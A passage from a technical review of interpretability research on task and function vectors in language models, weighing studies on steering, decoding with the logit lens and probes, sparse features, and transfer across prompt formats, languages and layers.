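where the cross-entropy CE is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Besides the vector for the top 100 words, they built one for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and tested both on zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
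| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |

The rebuilt vectors matched the target probabilities closely, so a poor match to the top 100 words can't explain the low scores in that column. For antonyms, capitalization and French, the test shows that favouring the vector's top words isn't enough to induce the task.

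The capital and plural tasks keep a larger share of their accuracy, probably because knowing the kind of output nearly determines the answer. For example, France has only one capital, while many adjectives could follow "big".

In the last column, the antonym vector rebuilt from all words recovers most of the original's accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the original consists of preferences spread over thousands of words. A GPT-J vector has only 4,096 entries, and 50,000 probabilities contain enough information to determine almost all of them. A vector that matched every probability exactly would be nearly identical to the original, whatever the original contained, so a rebuilt vector is almost guaranteed to perform well if the match is close enough.

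The remaining loss may come from small mismatches or from the vector's length. The model normalizes a hidden state before applying the output matrix, so the length has little effect on the lens's output. For capitals, the vector rebuilt from all words did worse than the one rebuilt from 100, but the scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points between runs, so this reversal may be due to chance.

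The test also doesn't rule out the second possibility, because a vector could specify a set of outputs in a form that later layers can use but the output matrix can't decode.

### Tasks with the same outputs

Comparing vectors for tasks that share outputs is one way to look for information about the output set. Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each of seven tasks in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the cosine similarity of every pair. Vectors for the same task pointed in similar directions, while those for different tasks mostly did not. The exception was SNLI and RTE, two datasets that share the labels "true" and "false", whose vectors were moderately similar.

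Yang and colleagues then tested the SNLI vector on the other tasks. It gave 46.2% accuracy on RTE, 1.3% on capitals, 0.7% on capitalization, and zero on antonyms, film reviews and question classification. A vector trained on capitals, a task that shares no outputs with the others, didn't transfer to any of them. They conclude that overlap between the labels limits how far a vector can transfer.

The 46.2% score is close to chance, because RTE has only two labels and guessing between them would be right about half the time. SNLI has a third label, "maybe", and any "maybe" answers on RTE would pull the score below half. The SNLI vector therefore seems to make the model answer with suitable labels but not choose the right one, roughly as we would expect if the vector specified the set of labels and held nothing else useful for RTE.

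But besides sharing labels, both tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, and their prompts have nearly the same wording, including a list of the allowed answers. A cleaner test would use the labels "true" and "false" for an unrelated question, such as whether a sum is correct. The result might also be specific to learned vectors. Their training directly rewards a higher probability for the correct label, so their direction would be expected to have something to do with the labels.

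The function vectors for the next and previous item in a series show that some vectors hold more than information about outputs.

Todd and colleagues provide further evidence from tasks on lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to copy the first country, copy the last one, or name the capital of either. They built a vector for the last country's capital without using any demonstrations of that task:

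$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

The tasks "first capital" and "last capital" both output capital cities, so a vector that specified only the outputs would not distinguish them. In GPT-J, the combined vector gave the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted from that task and 32% for ten demonstrations. In this case, information about which item to use and what to do with it seems to form separate parts that can be added together.

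Combining vectors works for some tasks but not others. The combined vector scored 76% for capitalizing the last word, compared with 64% for the extracted one, but only 6% for translating the last word into French, compared with 16%. Both vectors scored below 10% for antonyms of the last word. Yang and colleagues found that learned vectors can also be combined. Adding their vectors for English to French and masculine to feminine made the model turn "actor" into "actrice" more accurately than demonstrations did.

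### Splitting task vectors into sparse features

Researchers can also describe a vector using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a list of thousands. They interpret a feature by reading the passages of ordinary text in which it is most active. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to task vectors, mainly in Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers.

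The vectors were averages of the hidden states of arrow tokens at layer 12. The autoencoder split each vector into more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had less effect than the original. One likely reason is that the autoencoder was trained on individual hidden states, which are unlike an average over many prompts.

They therefore adjusted the features' weights $\theta$ by gradient descent. If $v_\theta$ is the vector that the weighted features add up to, the method minimizes

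$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x, v_\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term is low when injecting $v_\theta$ on a zero-shot prompt $x$ makes the right answer $y$ likely. The second penalizes each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In Gemma 1 2B, this optimization removed about 70% of the active features while preserving or improving the vector's effect. In tests that included larger Gemma 2 models, it removed 50 to 80%.

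Some of the surviving features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, such a feature is active just before the model would have to complete the task. For example, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", and a feature for translation into English is active just before the English words in phrases such as "jihad, or struggle". In prompts with demonstrations, 90% of these features' total activation was on the arrows.

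The translation feature is good evidence that the vector holds more than a set of possible outputs. The feature is active where the next word should be a translation of an earlier one, so its activity depends on the relation between the two words. A feature that only marked the output as English would be active almost everywhere in an English text, because the next word there is nearly always English.

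A single injected execution feature could partly replace the full task vector. Most features improved one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation tasks, however, shared a general translation feature and needed a second feature for the language, so at least some task vectors have parts with different meanings.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also found task-detection features one layer earlier, with 97% of their activation on the demonstrations' outputs. Removing a task's detection feature substantially reduced the activity of its execution feature in most cases, though the link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and forming the "-ing" form of a verb. These results suggest that the model first detects that a demonstration contains, say, an antonym pair, and then passes that information to the arrow token.

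The method selects features because they make the right answer more likely, so it shares the main weakness of learned task vectors, which is that it might favour a combination that works over the one that best describes the original vector. People also name the features by reading the passages that activate them most strongly, and these may not be typical. But the optimization never used those passages, so their agreement with the tasks gives the interpretation some independent support.

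### Comparing steering with decoding

Nadaf makes the strongest case for the instruction account. Nadaf initially expected the opposite, that injection would sometimes fail even when the answer could be decoded from the model's hidden states. The study compared mean-difference vectors with three ways of decoding an answer.

The 12 tasks included antonyms, synonyms, capitals, Spanish translation, typical colours of objects, plurals, first letters, spelling words backwards and reversing the sentiment of a text. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Each task had 60 to 95 input–output pairs and eight prompt wordings.

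These prompts specify the task even without demonstrations, as in "The opposite of big is" or "antonym(big) =", so the vector doesn't have to supply the relation between input and output. It might only make the model give a short answer immediately instead of continuing the sentence. Success on "big →" would be stronger evidence that the vector contains an instruction, because that prompt doesn't specify the task.

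Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy was above 10%. The lens succeeded if, at its best layer, the first token of the answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens for more than 10% of prompts. With 12 tasks and six models, there are 72 cases:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The ten cases in the lower left are the main finding. In the most striking one, injecting the vector at layer 4 of the base Llama model gave 88.0% accuracy on capitals with the best of the eight wordings (the average was 66.5%), while the lens found the answer for at most 5.6% of prompts. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode "computational instructions" that the model carries out through pathways its output matrix can't decode.

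### Does the comparison support the conclusion?

The readings in this table come from runs without injection. A case in the lower left means that the answer was rarely among the model's most likely next tokens without injection, but the model often produced it with injection. Any effective task vector would give this result on a task the model otherwise does badly, whatever the vector contained, so the result doesn't show that the injected run reached its answer by a hidden route.

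Nadaf also applied the lens after injection, which is a better test. For capitals in base Llama, the highest reading at any later layer and with any wording was 7.8%, even though steering accuracy with the best wording was 88.0%. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vector changes the output in a way the lens cannot detect.

At the last layer, however, the lens gives the model's actual next-token probabilities, because it applies the model's final step to its final hidden state. If the answer's first token is among the top ten at that layer for fewer than 8% of prompts, the model can't be producing it as the next token for 88% of them. No hidden pathway in earlier layers could explain this discrepancy, so the two figures must measure different things.

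The appendices suggest how this could happen. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens (three for first letters and ten for sentiment), whereas the lens checks only the first. An answer that follows a quotation mark or a word such as "the" would count for steering but not for the lens.

The lens might also be checking for the wrong token. In Llama's vocabulary, a word with a space in front of it is a different token from the same word without one. Nadaf encodes each answer both ways and uses "whichever produces a valid first token", but both usually do. For first letters, the lens checks for the letter without a space. After "The first letter of apple is", a model would normally produce the letter with a space in front, so the lens would miss a correct answer.

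The first-letter task is a problem for the steering score too. The expected answer is a single letter, and the scoring accepts it anywhere in the output, apparently in upper or lower case, so an unrelated word containing that letter would count as correct. The scores with ordinary demonstrations are also suspicious. The instruction-tuned Gemma model got only 15% of first letters right after five demonstrations, which is hard to believe when it reached 100% on plurals. Three of the ten cases in the lower left are first-letter cases.

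Checking the first token in both measures, on the same injected runs, would show whether the two still differ. Until someone does this, the low readings after injection aren't good evidence that the vector works through pathways that can't be decoded.

Two smaller claims also conflict with the study's own tables. Nadaf states that steering accuracy equals or exceeds the lens reading for every task and model, but the three cases in the upper right are exceptions by definition. Spanish translation in the base Mistral model is another exception, since its lens reading is 100% and its best steering accuracy is 92%. Nadaf also states that steering is judged successful by its average accuracy over the wordings, but the ten cases include naming the category of an object in base Llama, which averages only 8.5%, because its best wording reached 40%.

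### The adjusted lens and the trained probe

The ordinary lens often fails at early layers because hidden states there have a different form from those at the end. Nadaf therefore repeated the test with a simplified version of the tuned lens, which first corrects each layer's hidden state:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and training sets $\delta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring $T_\ell(h)$ as close as possible to the final hidden state of the same run. Of 14 cases where steering worked and the ordinary lens failed, this adjustment changed only one, raising the reading for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama model from 4.7% to 12.8%.

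The number 14 conflicts with the ten cases in the main table, and Nadaf doesn't explain the difference. The most likely cause is the scoring of the sentiment task. For the main table, the lens only had to show whether the output should be positive or negative, and it did so for most prompts in five of the six models. If the later count instead required the first token of the answer, several sentiment cases would become undecodable. The text supports this explanation by listing sentiment among the undecodable cases for the instruction-tuned Gemma model in the second count but not in the first.

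The adjusted lens was very unlikely to find the missing answers. Its target is the final hidden state of a run without injection, and for capitals in base Llama, decoding that state puts the answer in the top ten for only 5.6% of prompts, so even a perfect correction would do no better. The adjustment also can't mix different entries of the hidden state. This restriction makes a failure weaker evidence that the information is missing, not stronger as Nadaf argues, because a weaker decoder is more likely to miss information that is there.

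The third decoder was a two-layer probe, again applied to runs without injection. The probe trained on 80% of the inputs and was tested on the rest. To check for shortcuts, Nadaf trained a control probe on the same states with the answers randomly reassigned, and required the real probe to beat it by at least five percentage points. The table gives steering accuracy for the best wording and top-ten accuracy for the decoders:

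| Case | Steering | Lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capitals | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama base, categories | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama instruct, first letters | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma instruct, first letters | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| Mistral instruct, capitals | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama base, first letters | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
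| Llama base, colours | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma instruct, colours | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Mistral instruct, colours | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Mistral instruct, synonyms | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

In the first five cases, the probe found information that the lens had missed. Nadaf describes the other five as "invisible to every decoder we tried" and treats them as the strongest evidence for the main claim.

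Three of those five concern colours, for which the test can't give a meaningful result. There are only about eight colour labels, so a probe that lists the common colours among its ten guesses will nearly always include the right one, whatever the object is. The real probe and the control both do this, so their scores can't differ much. Without the control, the probe's high score could be mistaken for evidence of colour information, but the control doesn't show that the information is absent.

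For synonyms, by contrast, most answers in the test set never occur in training, and a probe cannot learn to output a word it has never had as a label. For plurals in the base Gemma model, the probe scored zero while the plain lens found 80% of the answers. We can therefore conclude little from a failed probe on tasks where nearly every input has its own answer. The remaining case is first letters in base Llama, one of the cases where the lens test may have used the wrong target token.

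### Early injection and late answers

Nadaf also points to the gap between the layers where injection works best and the layers where the lens first detects the answer. For plurals in base Llama, the best injection layer averaged 8.0 across the wordings, and the lens first reached 10% at layer 24. Across the cases with both measurements, the median gap was 12 layers and the largest was 26. On this view, the vector starts a process that takes many layers to finish.

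That is plausible, and it fits the argument that a constant vector has to trigger further computation. But the gap doesn't distinguish an instruction from a specification of the output set, because later layers would have to combine either one with the query. The lens also tends to find answers only in late layers, with or without an injected vector. And the injections weren't always as early as layers 2 to 8, the range given in the abstract. Averaged over tasks, the best layer was about 11 of 32 in the Llama models, 13 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 42 in Gemma.

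### Differences between model families

After injection, the lens readings changed much more in some models than in others. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the reading for colours rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. In base Llama, the readings stayed below 4% for first letters and below 8% for capitals. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write information about the answer into the hidden state in Mistral, but redirect attention or feed-forward processing in Llama and Gemma without making the answer decodable.

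The near-zero changes in Llama and Gemma come only from tasks selected because the lens had failed on them. Across all 12 tasks, those with larger increases in lens readings tended to have higher steering accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 in base Llama and 0.82 in its instruction-tuned version. So on most tasks, successful injection in Llama leaves a trace that the lens can detect. Tokenizer differences could explain some of the remaining contrast between the models, if the lens measures the right version of a word in Mistral and the wrong one in Llama.

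The study's other evidence for two mechanisms is weak. One test patched hidden states between runs with vectors from different wordings and measured how much accuracy this recovered. The averages were 28 to 30% for the Llama models, 18 to 22% for Mistral and 10 to 21% for Gemma, so Mistral falls between the two families it is supposed to differ from. Longer vectors worked better only in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the correlation was 0.13. Even in that model, the lens reading rose by only 8 percentage points for capitals. Nadaf accordingly describes the contrast in an appendix as a tendency rather than a strict division between families.

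## Does the vector stay the same when the task is presented differently?

In many tests, a task vector still works on prompts that look different from the ones it came from, as it should if it holds something like an instruction to give the opposite. But different kinds of antonym prompt often produce vectors that point in different directions, which we might not expect if they all held the same instruction.

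### New layouts and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues extracted their function vectors from prompts with one layout. They added the same vectors at layer 9 of GPT-J on prompts with 20 other layouts, which had different labels and separators around the inputs and outputs. Across the six main tasks, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts and from 32.3% to 76.2% on shuffled-label prompts.

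Changing the layout lowered the scores by about 15 to 18 percentage points, from 57.5% and 90.8%, though Todd and colleagues call the performance similar. The effect varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 17 points on zero-shot prompts.

They also tried the antonym vector on ordinary sentences, with a query word in place of "x":

| Start of the sentence | GPT-J | With the antonym vector |
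|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer sentence about looking "x" up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last row is the most impressive because GPT-J wrote the antonym more than half the time even though the sentence calls for a synonym. This test is more lenient than the zero-shot one, though, since an answer counts if the antonym appears anywhere in the next five tokens, and the researchers added the vector again at every token the model generated.

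Other vectors worked on ordinary sentences too. With the capital-city vector, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with Amsterdam instead of tulips and windmills. With the French vector, it explained "daily" as "tous les jours". In another sentence it translated "link" as "lien" and then kept writing in French, so this vector does more than translate the query word.

### Transfer between wordings that name the task

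Nadaf ran a much larger transfer test on the 12 tasks and six models from the decoding study. Each task had eight prompt templates in four styles, including questions such as "What is the antonym of X?" Nadaf injected the mean-difference vector from each template into prompts that used each of the other seven, for a total of 4,032 ordered pairs (8 × 7 × 12 × 6).

The base Llama 3.1 8B model passed Nadaf's 10% accuracy threshold on nine tasks:

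| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Capital city | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Spanish translation | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Colour of an object | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capitalize | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 35.7% | 34.0% |

The average loss was only about four percentage points. Most of the large loss on Spanish came from a few templates that produced weak vectors. In all six models, a vector's accuracy on its own template correlated strongly with its accuracy on the others (0.80 to 0.93).

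Vectors also transferred about as well between styles (43.8% in base Llama) as within a style (42.4%). Nadaf concludes that they capture an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the prompt's style.

This conclusion goes too far because, as in the decoding tests, prompts such as "The opposite of X is" already specify the task. The vector might only strengthen a task that the model has identified without it. Even "Yesterday I X, so I" strongly suggests the past tense without mentioning it. Steering also worked better on tasks that the model did well without injection, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87.

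Nadaf's baselines were the same prompts without injection and prompts with five demonstrations. Injecting another task's vector, such as the one for plurals, would show how much of the benefit is specific to antonyms. Todd and colleagues' sentences are a harder test of transfer because they contain no request for an antonym.

### Different demonstrations in the same format

Hendel and colleagues tested whether a task's vector stays the same by extracting 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Each task formed its own cluster. The distances between the vectors themselves were also smaller within tasks than between them, which is important to check because t-SNE can make clusters look more separate than they are.

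So the hidden-state task vector depends much more on the task than on the particular examples. But all these prompts presented the task as pairs joined by an arrow, so we can't tell from this result whether the vector changes with the format.

### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson varied the format and language of prompts for seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms, categories, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and English multiple-choice prompts. The multiple-choice prompts listed four options after each query, and the answer was the letter of the correct one. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights.

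Function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, but vectors for different concepts had a mean similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B when they came from the same type of prompt. The format evidently influences the vector's direction much more than the concept does.

The function vectors still grouped by format when the researchers had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter, so the type of output can't be the only reason for the difference. The use of different heads can't be the only reason either, because three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were among the ten most important for all three formats, and their outputs for the same concept were nearly at right angles across formats.

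The heads' outputs nevertheless carried useful information across formats. The researchers recorded average outputs on multiple-choice prompts and patched them, one head at a time, into open-ended English prompts with mismatched examples. The best head raised the correct answer's probability by 23 percentage points on average. When they patched outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts, the best head raised it by only two points, perhaps because information about antonyms doesn't help much with choosing a letter.

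### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs stay similar across formats. They ran the model on 1,050 prompts and compared a head's outputs $a(p_i)$ and $a(p_j)$ for every pair of prompts. A head scores highly if the pairs with similar outputs are the ones that share a concept:

$$\text{score}(a) = \rho\Big(\cos\big(a(p_i), a(p_j)\big),\ s_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the two prompts show the same concept, regardless of format, and 0 otherwise. $\rho$ is a rank correlation over all pairs. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the best heads, few of which are function vector heads.

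This selection guarantees some stability across formats, so the injection tests matter more. Each test prompt contained three demonstrations of one concept, then two English-to-French translations and a query. Without injection, the models tended to continue translating into French. The researchers used injection to try to steer them back to the first concept.

For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added each antonym vector:

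| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French prompts | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice prompts | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of the French words for sweet, "sucré" and "doux". The opening bracket is how answers begin in the multiple-choice prompts. So the function vectors carried over part of the format of the prompts they came from.

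Across concepts, function vectors from open-ended English prompts had the largest effect, but those from other formats were often much weaker. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. In a version of the test with Spanish antonyms, concept vectors from English prompts made the model produce the Spanish antonym. This suggests that concept vectors strengthen the concept, while the prompt determines the language.

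However, concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows but can't induce it on their own, so they are not task vectors in the sense used here.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vector heads might detect the task while function vector heads make the model carry it out. Alternatively, the concept vector heads might be a backup that the model doesn't normally need. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

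### Instructions instead of demonstrations

A prompt can also describe the task in words, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the function vector method to such instructions. These prompts had no demonstrations whose labels could be shuffled, so they replaced each instruction with unrelated text of similar length and probability. They then measured how much inserting each head's average output from runs with the real instruction restored the right answer.

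They applied this to about 50 of the tasks that Todd and colleagues assembled. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The vectors worked better in post-trained models, which developers have taught to follow instructions.

The top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven heads in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. The 8B models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average, roughly a tenth of the observed overlap. The two ways of presenting a task therefore seem to use some of the same heads, although most of them differ, as Davidson and colleagues emphasize.

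Injecting both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than injecting either alone in three of the four main models. The vectors may contain complementary information, but part of the benefit came from a stronger injection, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some of the comparisons. The advantage of using two different vectors was clearer when the researchers chose the best layer for each model.

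The researchers also mixed the two methods by selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the normal ones, but those built from instruction heads and demonstration outputs usually did better than those built from demonstration heads and instruction outputs. So the heads that matter for instructions also contribute somewhat when the model reads demonstrations, and demonstration heads contribute less when it reads instructions.

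Instruction vectors from post-trained models also worked in three of the five corresponding base models, with accuracy close to that in the post-trained models. The other two, both Llama 3.2 models, barely benefited or got slightly worse. Since the vectors can work in a base model, post-training may mainly improve how a model forms the vector from an instruction, and matter less for how later layers use it.

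Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more overlap by selecting heads differently. (A different team trained task vectors by gradient descent.) They applied the logit lens to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task. For example, one head's output in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct decoded to words such as "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a prompt that showed only countries and their capitals.

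On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The criterion is loose, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words describes the task in at least 10% of prompts. But when the researchers patched the heads' average outputs, multiplied by a constant, into zero-shot prompts such as "Japan:", outputs from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

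These results don't contradict those of Davidson and colleagues, because the two studies select different heads. Davidson and colleagues rank heads by how much they restore the right answer, while the other study selects them for the words in their output. A model may use mostly different function vector heads for instructions and demonstrations and still have a common representation of the task, which Davidson and colleagues note they can't rule out.

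### Transfer between languages

A vector for translation from English into French could specify French or translation in general. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested this in three small multilingual models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya. They extracted function vectors for translating single English words into French, German and Spanish. They then injected each vector on zero-shot prompts with 120 other English words. For each of ten languages, they checked how high the correct translation ranked among the model's possible next tokens.

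The correct translation moved up in all ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. The three vectors also came from many of the same heads. The top ten heads for each direction had eight in common in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya.

A translation can rise in rank without the model producing it. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still far from being the answer. A vector that favoured foreign words in general, regardless of their meaning, would also improve these ranks.

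The individual words are therefore better evidence. For "password", the injection in Gemma made related words more likely in Italian, French, Spanish and Russian, so it did more than favour foreign text. The effect was multilingual in both models but very uneven across languages. In Llama, the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" rose by 21 percentage points, while the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words gained about half a point or less.

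The researchers also removed the vector's direction from the hidden states:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the function vector scaled to length one. Correct translations then fell in the rankings, including those in languages other than the one used for extraction. Accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most one or two points, so the removal didn't simply damage the model.

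A vector can contain both a general signal to translate and a weaker signal for one language. Kharlapenko and colleagues' sparse features for translation had this structure. It could reconcile the idea of a language-independent translation vector with Todd and colleagues' French vector, which made GPT-J write French. Opiełka and colleagues also found that when the new prompt contained French translations, function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French words almost as much as those from French prompts did. The vector seems to have pushed the model towards a foreign language, while the prompt determined which one.

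*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even closer match for a different task, emotion detection, between vectors from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian demonstrations. Their cosine similarity was 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3 8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, and vectors from one language remained effective in others. The high similarities alone are weak evidence of a shared representation of emotion detection, since vectors for different concepts in the same format had a similarity of 0.90 in Opiełka and colleagues' study. Comparing these vectors with vectors for another task in the same five languages would help show how much of the similarity is specific to emotion detection.

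### How different directions can have the same effect

A simple example can explain why a vector may transfer well even if its direction changes. Suppose a vector has four entries, which represent antonyms, synonyms, the open-ended format and the multiple-choice format. All the numbers are invented:

- Antonyms, open-ended: (1, 0, 3, 0)
- Synonyms, open-ended: (0, 1, 3, 0)
- Antonyms, multiple-choice: (1, 0, 0, 3)

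Each vector has length $\sqrt{10}$. The two open-ended vectors specify different tasks but have a cosine similarity of 9/10 = 0.9. The two antonym vectors contain the same task information, but their similarity is 1/10 = 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. If later layers respond only to the first two entries on some new prompt, the antonym vectors will have identical effects and the synonym vector will have a different effect.

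These values resemble the ones Opiełka and colleagues measured. They argue that a shared abstract concept should show up in the cosine similarity, but a large format component can hide it, as in the example. A fairer test would be to subtract each format's average vector over all concepts before comparing. Their patching result also suggests that the two formats share some information, since outputs from multiple-choice prompts helped on open-ended ones.

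However, the format components of real vectors sometimes affect the output. The multiple-choice vector, for example, promoted an opening bracket instead of "sweet". Whether two vectors have the same effect therefore depends on the prompt the model is processing when they are added.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues more generally that infinitely many steering vectors can have the same effect, so we can't tell from the output which one the model normally uses. If a small change to the hidden state in some direction doesn't affect the output, adding that direction to a steering vector changes the vector but not its effect. One gap in this argument is that a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

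They also compared two ways of extracting vectors for traits such as formality and politeness. The two vectors for each trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the texts produced with them scored similarly on that trait. This is limited support because the comparison measures only the difference between the two vectors' effects, so two vectors that both did very little would also produce similar scores. The vectors also represented style and attitude rather than tasks.

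Nadaf's transfer results provide a more direct test with task vectors. Knowing only the task explained 40 to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the cosine similarity between the vector from the source template and the one from the target template explained at most another 1.1 percentage points:

$$R^2_{\text{task and cosine}} - R^2_{\text{task}} \le 0.011$$

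Nadaf also found thousands of cases with a cosine similarity above 0.80 in which accuracy after transfer was below 40%.

But these figures probably understate how much direction matters. Base Llama alone has 4,616 such cases but only 672 template pairs, so the count must include the same pair at several layers. The regression appears to combine layers as well, because the p-values for the overall correlations imply more than 10,000 observations per model. An injection at an unsuitable layer fails regardless of the vector's direction, so combining layers would obscure any effect of the angle. Repeating the regression at each task's best layer would show whether vectors that point the same way really transfer no better.

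## Why does the choice of layer matter, and how do later layers use the vector?

A vector that induces a task at one layer can do almost nothing at another. In the 2023 experiments, injection worked best in the early and middle layers and failed near the end of the model. Later experiments with trained vectors showed that this failure was partly due to the extracted vectors rather than the layers. They also suggest that, on at least one task, the later layers mainly turn the vector towards possible answer words.

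### Accuracy at each layer

Todd and colleagues added each function vector to one layer at a time and measured zero-shot accuracy. On most tasks, accuracy was highest when the vector was added in the early and middle layers, then fell steeply to nearly zero. It fell around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The largest models had the strongest effects and the steepest falls.

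The curve was flatter in GPT-J for tasks that ask the model to pick an item out of the query. Injecting the vector at a late layer might pick out the one animal in a list just by making animal words more likely. But in Llama 2 13B and 70B, the curve often fell at late layers on these tasks too.

Hendel and colleagues, who replace the hidden state instead of adding to it, also found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate layer. The peak was at a similar layer in all their models, even though the LLaMA models alone range from 32 to 60 layers. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* searches for the best injection layer only in the first third of each model, on the grounds that accuracy drops sharply after that.

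Replacing the hidden state at a late layer is almost bound to fail. By the last few layers, the state at the arrow after the dummy query "Plum" contains a prediction for "Plum". Copying that state into the run on "Corn" copies the wrong answer, and few attention heads remain to bring in information about corn.

Even so, replacement sometimes works better than addition at late layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, compared the two methods in GPT-J and Qwen3 4B. When the task was to pick out the negating word in a sentence, function vectors did well in the middle layers and hidden-state task vectors in the late layers, with accuracies of about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacement, unlike addition, can overwrite what earlier layers have computed. The only negating words in their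 data were "not", "no" and "n't", so a simpler explanation may be that a late state copied from another sentence would often already contain the right answer.

### Does late failure imply nonlinear computation?

Todd and colleagues conclude from their curves that function vectors "trigger late-layer nonlinear computations". If a function vector were only an offset between words, which moves "France" to "Paris" when added, the running sum would carry it to the output from any layer, so late injection would work as well as early injection. Todd and colleagues contrast function vectors with the vectors in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which do resemble word offsets and work best in late layers and hardly at all in early ones.

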